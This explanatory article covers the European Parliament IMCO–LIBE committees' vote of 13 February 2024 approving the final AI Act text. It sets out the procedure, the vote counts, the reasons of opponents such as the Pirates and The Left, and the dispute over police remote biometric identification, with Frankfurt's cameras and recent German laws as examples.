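# The European Parliament committees' vote on the final AI Act text, 13 February 2024

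## What the committees voted on and how the vote went

On 13 February 2024, two committees of the European Parliament approved the final text of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a handful of uses, places duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other systems with light duties or none. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) met and voted as one body. Their approval sent the text, which was not yet law, to the plenary, the full Parliament, which approved it a month later.

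The text was a compromise that Parliament's negotiators had struck with EU governments in December 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a summary for the press issued on the day of the vote, lists bans on social scoring and manipulative AI, limits on police use of biometrics, a right for citizens to complain, and rules for the large models behind products such as chatbots. The two contentious parts were the rules on remote biometric identification (RBI) and on general-purpose AI models. RBI means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The text forbids police to use it in principle, then lists exceptions. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks. Their developers must meet transparency requirements, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate their models, assess the risks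 and report incidents.

### Why two committees shared the file

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments. The two decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021).

Most proposals go to one lead committee, but this one fell within the remits of two, IMCO and LIBE. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, the official record of the file, shows that the Commission based the proposal on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 covers the internal market, which is IMCO's responsibility, and Article 16 covers the protection of personal data, which is LIBE's. Under Rule 58 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, its president and group leaders can order a joint procedure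 when a matter of major importance falls "indissociably" within the remit of several committees. The committees then share the lead role, work from a single draft report under both chairs, and hold a joint vote.

Parliament referred the Act to IMCO and LIBE on 7 June 2021 and announced their joint procedure on 16 December 2021, according to the committees' report (European Parliament, 2023). The culture, industry and legal affairs committees had associated status, which gave them a stronger say over the parts within their remits.

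When committees handle a file jointly, each has its own rapporteur, the member of the European Parliament (MEP) who leads the work on a law, drafts the committee's report and heads the negotiating team. IMCO's rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe. Both took up the role on 1 December 2021. The other political groups, which are alliances of national parties, followed the file through shadow rapporteurs, who could also join the negotiations.

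### From proposal to deal

The committees discussed the proposal at five meetings in 2022 and voted on their own version on 11 May 2023. This version was a negotiating mandate, and it was much stricter than the Commission's draft on several points. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, members wanted to ban real-time remote biometric identification (RBI on live footage) in publicly accessible spaces. They also wanted to ban RBI on recorded footage, except to prosecute serious crimes once a judge had given permission. They added obligations for foundation models, which the final text calls general-purpose AI models.

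The plenary backed this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The European Parliament's minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Act ***I (vote)* (2023), show that members also sent the file back to the two committees that day. Parliament had adopted amendments but had not finished its first reading, so the negotiators could still bring back a different text for the plenary to adopt at that stage.

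Talks with the governments began the same evening. These talks, known as trilogues, are closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission look for a common text. The rapporteurs lead Parliament's side, and a committee chair presides over it. Further rounds followed in July and October, and the last ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, wrote that the last round had lasted 37 hours and called it an "ultramarathon" in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023).

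The negotiators' agreement was provisional because they could not bind the institutions that sent them. The governments' ambassadors, who meet in a committee known as Coreper, approved the text first, on 2 February 2024. Germany's economics ministry, BMWK (2024), reported that the approval was unanimous. That had not looked certain, since France and Germany had raised late concerns about the rules for foundation models. The Parliament's committees voted eleven days later.

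### One vote on the whole text

Members of IMCO and LIBE had to vote on the text as a whole, and could not amend it or vote separately on parts such as the police exceptions. Under Rule 74(4), in the May 2023 edition of Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2023), the responsible committee decides on a provisional agreement "by way of a single vote by a majority of the votes cast". An MEP who supported the ban on social scoring but opposed the police exceptions had to weigh one against the other. The 71 votes in favour therefore don't show how many members supported any particular article.

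Amendments were still formally possible in plenary. Under Rule 59(3), the plenary also takes a single vote on a provisional agreement, but a political group or a minimum number of members may ask it to vote on amendments instead. However, Coreper had approved a specific text, and any change by the plenary would have made it different from the deal the Council's ambassadors had accepted.

It is harder to say what a rejection on 13 February would have meant, because Rule 74(4) provides that an agreement goes to the plenary "if approved" and does not cover the alternative. A rejection would not have ended the Act immediately, since only the plenary can reject a proposal on Parliament's behalf. But there would have been no agreed text to put before the plenary under that rule, and the obvious remedy, more talks with the Council, needed time that Parliament hardly had. European elections were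 due in June, and Parliament's advance notice of the meeting, reproduced in IEU Monitoring (2024), said final adoption was planned before the end of April. That left about eleven weeks to reopen a compromise that had taken six months to reach and that every government had just accepted. The more likely result was a delay into the next Parliament, with new members, a different balance between the groups and possibly new rapporteurs. Members who disliked parts of the deal will have known this, which gave them a reason to vote for it anyway. The count does not show how many did so for that reason.

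### The meeting

The draft agenda, published in Spanish as the European Parliament's *Proyecto de orden del día* (2024), scheduled the meeting for 9.30 to 10.00 in room Spaak 1A002 in Brussels. Apart from the adoption of the agenda and the chair's announcements, the only item was an electronic vote on the provisional agreement. The result was available at 9.43, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). Parliament's press release is timed 9.46, so the press office had presumably written most of it beforehand.

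In a short speech before the vote, Benifei called it a "historic day" and hoped that the law would lead to "a human-centric model for AI all over the world" (Clark, 2024, *EU’s AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*). He also looked ahead to applying the law and spoke of "long and difficult negotiations" (Baccini, 2024, *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). Tudorache recalled the very long hours spent negotiating and joked that "we did not deserve to suffer so much". After the vote, Anna Cavazzini, the Green MEP who chaired IMCO, spoke of an "overwhelming majority" and of "the first AI act in the world".

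The AI Act was not yet law after the committee vote, because the full Parliament and the national ministers still had to vote on it. The headline of Reuters' *EU lawmakers ratify political deal on artificial intelligence rules* (2024) was therefore inaccurate, since a committee cannot ratify the deal. Clark's description of the law as "all but passed" was more accurate.

### The count against May 2023

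Cavazzini's description of the result as an "overwhelming majority" is fair. Of the 86 members who voted, 71 (82.6 percent) were in favour, 8 (9.3 percent) were against and 7 (8.1 percent) abstained. Even if abstentions count as votes cast, 44 votes would have been enough for a majority.

This vote can be compared with the same two committees' vote of May 2023, for which there are two counts. Parliament's press release gave 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. The official list of names, the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), has 83 in favour and the same numbers of votes against and abstentions. The committees' report also has 83 in favour. The table uses the roll call for May 2023 and adds the two plenary votes.

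| Vote | Text | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO and LIBE, 11 May 2023 | Parliament's draft mandate | 83 | 7 | 12 | 81.4% |
| Plenary, 14 June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | 499 | 28 | 93 | 80.5% |
| IMCO and LIBE, 13 February 2024 | Provisional agreement | 71 | 8 | 7 | 82.6% |
| Plenary, 13 March 2024 | Provisional agreement | 523 | 46 | 49 | 84.6% |

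Votes in favour fell from 83 to 71 because fewer committee members voted in 2024, 86 compared with 102 on the earlier roll call. The share in favour rose by about one percentage point. Votes against went from seven to eight, too small a change to draw conclusions from, particularly as the members voting were not all the same. The plenary figures are large enough to show a shift. Votes against rose there from 28 to 46 while abstentions fell by almost half, so more members took a side on the final text.

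Although the totals were steady, members were voting on different kinds of text. In May 2023 they voted on Parliament's own position. All 23 S&D members and all 11 Greens/EFA members on the roll call voted in favour. Of the seven votes against, four came from The Left, two from the centre-right European People's Party and one from the conservative ECR group. Five of the twelve abstentions came from the far-right Identity and Democracy group and three from Renew. Nine months later the committees voted on a compromise with the governments, in which Parliament had given up its full ban on real-time RBI, so a member could consistently support the first text and oppose the second.

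### From the committees to the statute book

On the day of the committee vote, Reuters and Baccini expected the plenary vote in April, with Baccini giving the date as 10 or 11 April. The full Parliament voted earlier, on 13 March 2024, and approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Lawyers and linguists still had to check the text, and Parliament planned to adopt their corrections before its term ended. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August 2024.

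Under the timetable that the committees approved, the bans would apply six months after the Act entered into force, the rules for general-purpose AI after twelve months and most of the Act after twenty-four, while some obligations for high-risk systems would apply after thirty-six. On 16 June 2026, Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act. According to the Council of the EU's note on that vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the governments were expected to approve the position, and the Omnibus would then be adopted in Parliament's wording.

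## Who opposed or abstained, and what they said

Eight members voted against the AI Act in committee on 13 February 2024 and seven abstained, but it has not been possible to establish who they all were. The press release and news reports of the day give only totals, though a list of names like the one for May 2023 may well exist. Two opponents published their reasons that day. For the rest, the best guide is the plenary vote of 13 March 2024, which shows how each political group divided. The plenary figures show where dissent lay in Parliament as a whole, but not who dissented in committee, because most members who voted in plenary sat on neither committee.

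### The Pirate Party statement

Marcel Kolaja of the Czech Pirate Party, who sat on IMCO, and Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party, who sat on LIBE, opposed the deal. Both belonged to the Greens/EFA group, and their parties are small and campaign mainly on privacy and digital rights. *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (European Pirates, 2024) gives their reasons.

Kolaja liked several parts of the text, including the ban on social scoring, which he associated with China. He also took credit for the rules on e-proctoring, software that watches students during online exams and flags suspected cheating. He had steered the culture committee's opinion on the Act and negotiated these rules. He worried that such software falsely accuses students, especially those with disabilities or dark skin. In Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*, a press release from the day of the plenary vote, Kolaja gave the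 example of a badly trained program that mistakes noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating. The Act classifies e-proctoring software as high-risk rather than banning it, so the software has to meet stricter requirements.

Kolaja said the Pirates could not vote in favour because national governments had managed to "cripple" the law, although Parliament had started from a good position. He objected to the police exceptions. In March he said that the Act should have banned cameras that can track "who has been where, when, and with whom", but that it explicitly legalised them instead.

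Breyer was harsher. He agreed that AI needed regulating but called the Act "an instruction manual" for governments that wanted to introduce biometric mass surveillance. Besides facial recognition, he objected to behaviour monitoring, racial classification and "video lie detector" technology, and said the Act would not stop EU governments, including Hungary's, from using them. He argued that the exceptions could justify permanent surveillance of any public space, since police were already looking for over 6,000 people under European arrest warrants for the offences the Act lists.

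Neither man said in the February statement whether he had voted against or abstained. A garbled copy of a news report, *EU AI Act secures committees backing ahead of full parliament vote*, attributes "a couple" of the votes against to the Pirates. That is probably right, given how firmly they rejected the deal, but the copy is weak evidence, and six votes against would still be unexplained.

The European Parliament's roll call of May 2023 shows that Breyer and Kolaja both supported Parliament's draft. They turned against the Act after it lost the full ban on real-time remote biometric identification, which fits the reason they gave. Before the plenary vote, the Pirates announced that they would vote against the Act.

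### How the groups voted in plenary

The table uses figures that the HowTheyVote project compiled from the European Parliament's roll-call results for 13 March 2024.

| Group | Political leaning | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right | 153 | 1 | 4 | 97% |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre-left | 129 | 0 | 1 | 99% |
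| Renew Europe | Liberal | 80 | 2 | 7 | 90% |
| Greens/EFA | Green and regionalist | 58 | 6 | 0 | 91% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Conservative | 38 | 8 | 13 | 64% |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | Far right | 41 | 1 | 11 | 77% |
| The Left | Left-wing | 4 | 21 | 4 | 14% |
| Non-attached members | Mixed | 20 | 7 | 9 | 56% |

The Left was the only group in which most members declined to support the Act. It cast fewer than 5 percent of all votes but 21 of the 46 votes against. Critics on the right were more likely to abstain. ECR and ID together accounted for 24 of the 49 abstentions and only nine votes against.

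The non-attached members belonged to no group and had little in common, so their vote figures are almost no guide to their motives. Two of them expressed different views in the debate on 12 March, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan, recalled that Spain had spied on Catalans with Pegasus spyware and doubted that governments would use the exceptions in good faith. Edina Tóth, a Hungarian, welcomed rules that she said protected consumers and left room for innovation.

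Abir Al-Sahlani, a Swedish member of Renew, supported Parliament's draft in the joint committee in May 2023 but voted against the final text in plenary. It is unknown whether she took part in the February 2024 committee vote or, if she did, how she voted.

### The Left's objections

Cornelia Ernst, a German member of The Left, and Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member, had both voted in the joint committee in May 2023. In *Strasbourg Focus* (2024), The Left's briefing for journalists before the plenary session, Ernst welcomed the Act's protections for employees whose employers use AI. But she said a long list of exceptions had effectively overturned Parliament's ban on real-time facial recognition, and she called the Act a "missed opportunity". In the debate she added that it lacked bans on AI in migration and border control.

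Ernst also complained that the Act still allowed emotion recognition, which she called "mumbo jumbo", and predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. Her claim that the law treated these systems as high-risk and did not ban them was too sweeping, because it banned some uses of both. Benifei told the plenary that the Act prohibited emotion recognition at work and in places of study, and that an algorithm could no longer predict whether a specific person would commit a crime. Sergey Lagodinsky, the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur in LIBE, described the second ban more cautiously, as covering "certain instances of predictive policing". Ernst had a fair point about how narrow the bans were, since they did not cover emotion recognition outside workplaces and education.

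Konečná, speaking for the group in plenary, was angrier about how the deal was reached. She accused the Commission's president of wanting to be first regardless of whether the regulation was any good, and hoped the next Parliament would not be pushed into an agreement no matter what. She said that the text permitted biometric surveillance and that the profits of the richest had won out over safety. She said she rejected it, and that it would be better to come second than to signal to the world that spying on citizens was acceptable.

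Sandra Pereira, a Portuguese member of The Left who does not appear on the May 2023 roll call, agreed that the law's exceptions legitimised a set of practices. Her main concern, though, was work, which no compromise on facial recognition would have addressed. She said that in a society driven by profit, employers would use AI to exploit workers further, and she wanted the benefits of AI to go into shorter hours, higher wages and earlier retirement.

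In a statement quoted in Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024), The Left group said the EU had put "the interests of Big Tech" ahead of citizens' safety in its rush to be first. The group also criticised the exemptions for national security.

The loss of the ban on real-time remote biometric identification explains the Pirates' opposition better than The Left's. Ernst and Konečná of The Left had already voted against Parliament's draft in May 2023, when it still contained the ban, and none of the group's six members on that roll call supported the draft. The later concessions to governments gave them a further reason to object.

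### The FDP and the fear of over-regulation

Svenja Hahn, of Germany's liberal Free Democrats (FDP), was Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. She had voted for Parliament's draft in May 2023. She criticised the final text over both innovation and civil liberties while speaking for a group that mostly supported it.

She told the plenary that the law still contained bureaucracy and unclear wording, which big technology companies would cope with more easily than small and medium-sized firms. She asked the Commission to clear up the uncertainties so that the law would not hold back innovation. She was pleased with other parts, including a definition of AI in line with international usage and the "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test systems under supervision.

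On civil liberties, Hahn said Parliament had failed to get member states to accept a ban on real-time biometric surveillance but had secured important legal hurdles to its use. She had also fought for stricter rules on predictive policing and on identifying people in recorded footage. In January she had complained that a redrafted text let police search recordings without a court's approval, as Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reported. Some of her objections matched Breyer's, but she thought Parliament had improved the Commission's proposal, while he found the outcome intolerable.

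Hahn said in Renew Europe's press release after the plenary vote that she had wanted "an even more innovation-friendly regulation" but that AI developers now had a legal framework to work with. She did not say there or in the debate how she had voted, and her criticisms do not prove that she opposed the Act or abstained.

The centre-right raised similar worries. Axel Voss, a German EPP member who had drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, told the plenary that the law would suit a leading AI nation, but that Europe was not one. He warned against turning the EU into the world's "Knöllchen-Behörde", roughly its parking-ticket office, and asked for quick guidance, better access to training data and a lot of help for smaller companies. His name is not on the two committees' May 2023 roll call. Dita Charanzová, a Czech member of Renew who had abstained in that vote, said in March that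 the Act "must not tie the hands of our companies".

All three spoke as people who expected to work with the law. Only five of the EPP's 158 voters did not support it. Many members who feared over-regulation chose to press for lighter implementation instead of opposing the law, so more members shared that fear than voted against it.

### The AfD and the rest of the right

The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), part of the ID group, had various objections. Christine Anderson (2024), in *AI*, explained why she and her AfD colleagues had abstained in plenary. She did not mention a seat on either committee there, and she is not on the May 2023 roll call.

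Much of what Anderson said resembles the civil-liberties case against the Act. She asked what would stop police from using biometric surveillance to search the whole population instead of looking for particular criminals. She worried that banks might report people with unwelcome political views or restrict their payments, and that governments might build a social credit system like China's. She linked these concerns to internet censorship, which she said people remembered from the Covid restrictions.

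Some of these fears did not fit the Act well, since it bans social scoring and some of the predictive policing that Anderson also warned about. Her question about the police was more relevant, since the Pirates and The Left also objected to the Act's exceptions for facial recognition.

Unlike them, Anderson also thought the EU might be regulating too much. She said over-regulation could make Europe fall further behind technologically and economically, called the legal text "imprecise and flawed", and complained that other parties had blocked the AfD's amendments. But she did not want to reject the text, because that "would have meant abandoning regulation altogether", including for high-risk technologies. The party was therefore asking for both more protection from the state and lighter regulation of industry, and by abstaining it avoided choosing between them.

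Another AfD member, Markus Buchheit, told the press that his party supported regulating AI in principle but wanted individual countries to do it, because the EU was too slow and bureaucratic and took hardly any account of national circumstances. He objected to EU law as such, so stronger limits on police cameras would not have met his objection. His name is also missing from the May 2023 roll call.

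The voting figures are consistent with Anderson's account. Eleven ID members abstained. Across all groups, 19 German members abstained, more than in any of the other large national delegations. At least eight of those Germans must have been from outside ID, but the totals do not show which parties they belonged to.

The rest of ID mostly disagreed with the AfD about surveillance. Jean-Lin Lacapelle, a French member who had voted for Parliament's draft in committee, spoke for the group in plenary. He was glad that police would be able to use AI to search for kidnapping victims, investigate possible Islamist attacks and fight child sexual abuse material, and that negotiators had rejected the left's wish to ban systems that predict illegal border crossings. Lacapelle credited their group with the exceptions that alarmed Anderson. Of the group's 53 voting members, 41 supported the Act.

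The reasons for the ECR's 21 votes against and abstentions are harder to find. Kosma Złotowski of Poland, who spoke for the group and had supported the draft in committee, listed its successes: an exemption for research and development, lighter burdens on small firms and guarantees for privacy. Vincenzo Sofo, an Italian who had abstained in May 2023, called the regulation a first step and then criticised Google's image generator for political correctness. Neither argued for rejecting the text.

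### The case for accepting a weaker law

Lagodinsky shared some of the critics' objections but defended the Act. He had followed it for the Greens in LIBE, though he is not on the May 2023 roll call. In the plenary debate he admitted that the law was weaker than Parliament had wished, and said that the Greens would have liked a complete ban on biometric facial recognition and a comprehensive ban on using AI to observe behaviour. But he called it "much better, than no regulation at all". He cited gains including the ban on emotion recognition for students and employees, assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, and environmental obligations.

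Kim Van Sparrentak, the Greens' shadow rapporteur in IMCO, had voted for Parliament's draft in committee. She too wanted to go further, with bans that left no loopholes, binding environmental standards and mandatory testing for all large language models. But she called the vote "a revolutionary step", partly because of the Dutch child benefits scandal. Referring to the scandal in the group's press release, she said people would never again stand empty-handed against a computer.

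Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian who spoke for S&D and had also backed the draft in committee, blamed the Council for any shortcomings and said Parliament had fought for its citizens. Kolaja agreed about the governments' role, but the two differed over what Parliament should do once the governments had refused to give way.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compared the deal with. Breyer compared it with the ban Parliament had adopted in 2023 and saw a retreat that gave surveillance a legal basis. Lagodinsky considered even limited bans a gain over having no AI law. Lagodinsky's comparison was closer to the practical choice members faced on 13 February, because the committees could not restore the lost ban by amendment. But that does not settle the matter if Breyer was right that legal permission would encourage governments to use technology they might otherwise have left alone.

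Lagodinsky and Breyer, members of the same group, also disagreed about what the text allowed. In the plenary debate, Lagodinsky said that indiscriminate mass surveillance was "no more possible". Breyer described a Europe in which police scan everyone's face to find one person, and said the Act did not forbid this.

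## The dispute over police use of biometric identification

In February 2024 the committees approved far looser rules on police use of remote biometric identification (RBI) than they had backed nine months earlier. The earlier text banned live RBI in public spaces, but the final Act lets police use it for listed purposes if their country passes a law permitting it. The Act also sets fewer conditions for searching recorded footage.

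### The ban Parliament gave up

In May 2023 the committees were much more divided over the ban on live biometric identification than over the rest of their draft. They backed the ban by 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions, which Breyer called a "historic breakthrough", according to Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*. The draft's stated reason for the ban was that the technology puts its operators in "a position of uncontrollable power".

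The Commission's 2021 proposal had also banned live remote biometric identification, but with three exceptions for police, which Parliament's committees deleted. Just before the plenary vote of June 2023, the EPP tried to bring exceptions back. Its amendment would have allowed the technology to be used to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Members kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235, Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. They also voted down, by 327 to 233, an explanatory passage in which the EPP argued that "substantial benefits to society, persons and particularly children's safety and life" could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances.

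Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, told The European Conservative that effective policing required these emergency provisions. His argument is strongest for an abducted child or a planned attack, where the harm is grave and the police have little time. Tudorache answered at the time that police could still use RBI on recordings after a serious crime, with a judge's approval. That would help them find a suspect, but it could be too late to protect an abducted child.

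Opponents of any exception doubted that conditions on police use would work. Amnesty International adviser Mher Hakobyan said in *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* that no safeguards could prevent the harm facial recognition does to human rights. He cited Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. None of those places had the AI Act's conditions, so the research is better evidence of the technology's dangers than of how well the European rules would work.

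The governments made their case in closed talks, but their demands leaked. In *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, Henning published the list of changes the Council proposed in the December 2023 trilogue. The table compares the list with Parliament's position and the final Act.

| Point | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's demands, December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police | Full ban | Ban with exceptions | Ban with exceptions |
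| Types of offence that justify a live search for a suspect | None | 19 | 16 |
| Who approves live use | Not applicable | A judicial authority | A judicial or independent administrative authority |
| Deadline for seeking approval after an urgent start | Not applicable | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Offences that justify searching recordings for a suspect | Serious crimes | No minimum seriousness | Any criminal offence |
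| Approval for searching recordings | A judge, in advance | None, only notification | A judicial or administrative authority, within 48 hours, with an exception |

The Council made some concessions on live RBI. It removed computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from its list of offences and halved the deadline in urgent cases. But Parliament gave up the ban and accepted an exception that was in one respect broader than the EPP amendment it had rejected in June. The EPP's exception for criminals required a European arrest warrant, whereas the Act requires only that the police suspect someone of a listed offence.

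### What police must do before switching on live matching

Article 5 allows police to use live RBI for three groups of purposes, and only where strictly necessary. They may use it to look for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to try to prevent a terrorist attack or a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety, in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Finally, they may use it to locate or identify a person suspected of an offence listed in the European Commission's *Annex II*, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The listed offences include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage.

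Article 5 restricts live remote biometric identification only for law enforcement, so whether it applies depends on who matches the faces and why. For example, a city might want live face matching at its main railway station because robberies there have risen. If the city provides the equipment and leaves the matching to the police, Article 5 applies. Frankfurt did this, according to *Beschwerde gegen die Installation von Videoanlagen mit biometrischer Echtzeit-Fernidentifizierung* (2025), a complaint by Doña Carmen, an advice centre for sex workers. If the city matched faces for a purpose unrelated to crime or public security, it would have to comply with EU data protection law instead.

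The police also need a national law, because Article 5 does not itself give any force permission to use live RBI. Each member state decides whether to allow it, for which of the purposes and offences, and under what procedure. In a country without such a law, the police cannot use live RBI at the station.

Even if there is a law, the city's reason is too general. A rise in robberies is not a permitted purpose, because the police must be looking for a particular person or facing a particular threat. The list of offences includes armed robbery but not pickpocketing, so they might narrow the request to one man whom they suspect of an armed robbery and who usually arrives by train on Friday evenings.

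Before asking for approval, the police must assess how the system affects fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority then decides whether the search is necessary and proportionate, and limits when and where it can take place and whom the police can look for. A search limited to certain station platforms on Friday evenings for a few weeks might be approved, but one covering every entrance all day for a year would be much harder to justify.

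If the police learn that a man they are seeking is already on a train, they can start biometric matching at once. They must request authorisation within 24 hours and explain why they could not request it earlier, according to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. In an emergency they may register the system afterwards, but they cannot postpone the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Council had wanted to allow.

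The system compares the face of everyone who walks past the cameras with the man's. If it then reports a match, the police cannot take a decision that harms him legally on that basis alone. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

### Recorded footage and the redraft of 22 December

Police have more freedom with recorded footage than with live footage. Henning reported that the December 2023 deal would let them use post-remote biometric identification to look for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, although it was still unclear which crimes counted. Article 26(10) of the Act refers only to "a criminal offence".

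In January 2024, Hahn complained about searches without a court's approval in the full text that the Council had drafted by 22 December under Spain's presidency. Biometric Update, citing Politico, reported that she called the text an "attack on civil rights" and said the change had not been in the original deal. According to Table.Media, she also found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the text depart from the trilogue agreement on crucial points.

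The published accounts support the complaint that the text had changed on the seriousness of the crime. They described a limit that is missing from the Act, and Baccini was still reporting that limit on the day of the committee vote. It is less clear whether the Council broke the December deal or filled a gap left by it. The deal was political, and Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch predicted at the time that some questions would be settled only in the technical drafting.

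In its press release of 13 February, the European Parliament wrongly said that post-remote biometric identification "requires judicial authorisation". The European Commission's *Article 26* shows that an administrative authority can also give approval, provided that its decision is binding and a court can review it. Police can also search first and request approval up to 48 hours later.

The police need no authorisation when they first try to establish who a possible suspect is, as long as they rely on objective, verifiable facts with a direct connection to the crime. If a shop's camera films a thief, for instance, they can compare the face with their database to identify the thief. They would need authorisation to then search other recordings for the same person. Identifying an unknown face is one of the most obvious uses of the technology, so Hahn's criticism still applied to a large part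 of the final text.

Police still may not search recordings in an untargeted way, and each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop and delete the personal data. They must also record every use in the police file and report on their use each year.

In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, a statement by AlgorithmWatch, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) pointed out a weakness in the ban on untargeted searches. A foreseeable threat of an offence can be enough to justify a search. Read literally, the duty to seek authorisation applies only when police are looking for someone suspected or convicted of an offence, so a search prompted only by a threat may not need it.

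### Breyer's three claims

In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Patrick Breyer claimed that police could search recordings "even for petty offences", giving the examples of homeless people accused of trespassing and graffiti sprayers accused of damaging property. The claim is correct, since Article 26(10) sets no minimum sentence. However, whether trespassing is a crime depends on national law, and a search for a sprayer would still have to be strictly necessary. The Act leaves it to member states, which can adopt stricter rules, to exclude minor crimes.

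His claim that 6,000 arrest warrants across Europe would justify permanent surveillance of "any public space" is weaker. He gave no source for the figure. Even if the figure is right, police would need evidence that a wanted person was likely to pass a particular camera to show that scanning everyone there was necessary. A warrant does not provide that evidence.

Breyer did have a point about duration. Article 5 sets no maximum number of days, cameras or wanted people, and does not stop police from applying again when an authorisation runs out. A lenient authority could approve one search after another at the same station until the matching was close to permanent. How far his prediction comes true therefore depends largely on the judges and officials who decide the requests.

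Calling the Act an "instruction manual" for mass surveillance is partly fair. No earlier EU law specifically banned police from using live remote biometric identification, and a government that doesn't want it can decline to pass a national law allowing it. But a government that does want it can now copy the Act's list of purposes and say that EU law allows them. The German state of Hesse has done something close to this. Its police law permits live searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, much as Article 5 does.

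### Frankfurt and the new German laws

Hesse's police have used live facial recognition in the Bahnhofsviertel, the district around Frankfurt's main station, since July 2025. They started with six cameras and later added two more locations in the city centre, according to *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center* by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-liberties organisation that brings test cases. GFF and Doña Carmen, whose entrance faces one of the cameras, sued in December 2025.

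GFF's *Klagebegruendung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), the statement of claim, describes how the system works. Police load a picture of the person they are looking for. The software turns each face on camera into a vector, a string of numbers representing its features, and calculates how similar it is to the vector of the face in the picture. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system reports a hit, which an officer then assesses. The officers choose the threshold, and GFF objects that Hesse's law sets no binding rule for it. A lower threshold would find more of the people the police are looking for but also produce more false matches.

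The state replied that it immediately deletes the data of people who do not match. GFF argues that the law does not explicitly require this, and that scanning people interferes with their rights even if their data is deleted. It relies on a 2018 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said the same about automatic number-plate checks.

GFF also argues that Hesse's law breaches Article 5, because its rules on human oversight and reporting are not detailed enough and its emergency power is too broad. It wants the Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice to examine the case. Parliament's 2023 text would have made the whole system illegal, even with stricter rules.

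Supporters of police use can also point to the Frankfurt cameras. In October 2025 the cameras located a missing 16-year-old girl, whom officers then took into care, according to the police announcement listed in the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Helps Rescue Missing Teen in Frankfurt* (2025). The EPP had this kind of case in mind in 2023. One success does not show how often the system works, how many people it wrongly flags, or whether officers would have found her anyway, but a full ban would have ruled out this search.

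Germany is now extending live recognition well beyond Frankfurt. In July 2026 the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, proposed amending the federal police law to let the federal police compare live camera images with biometric data (*Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten*, 2026). According to *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), a commentary opposing the plans, the Bundestag voted on 10 July to allow AI cameras at railway stations, where the government plans to combine facial recognition with software that detects certain patterns of behaviour. Lower Saxony, Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein have also introduced bills on live recognition. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, sees these bills as part of a wider expansion of police powers built around AI.

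This is a sharp change for Germany. In March 2024 AlgorithmWatch could still point to an earlier government's coalition agreement, which promised to exclude biometric recognition in public spaces. The AI Act would have allowed Germany to keep that promise, but the later government chose not to. That supports Breyer's warning that governments would use the exceptions, but it does not show that they acted because of the Act.

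### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

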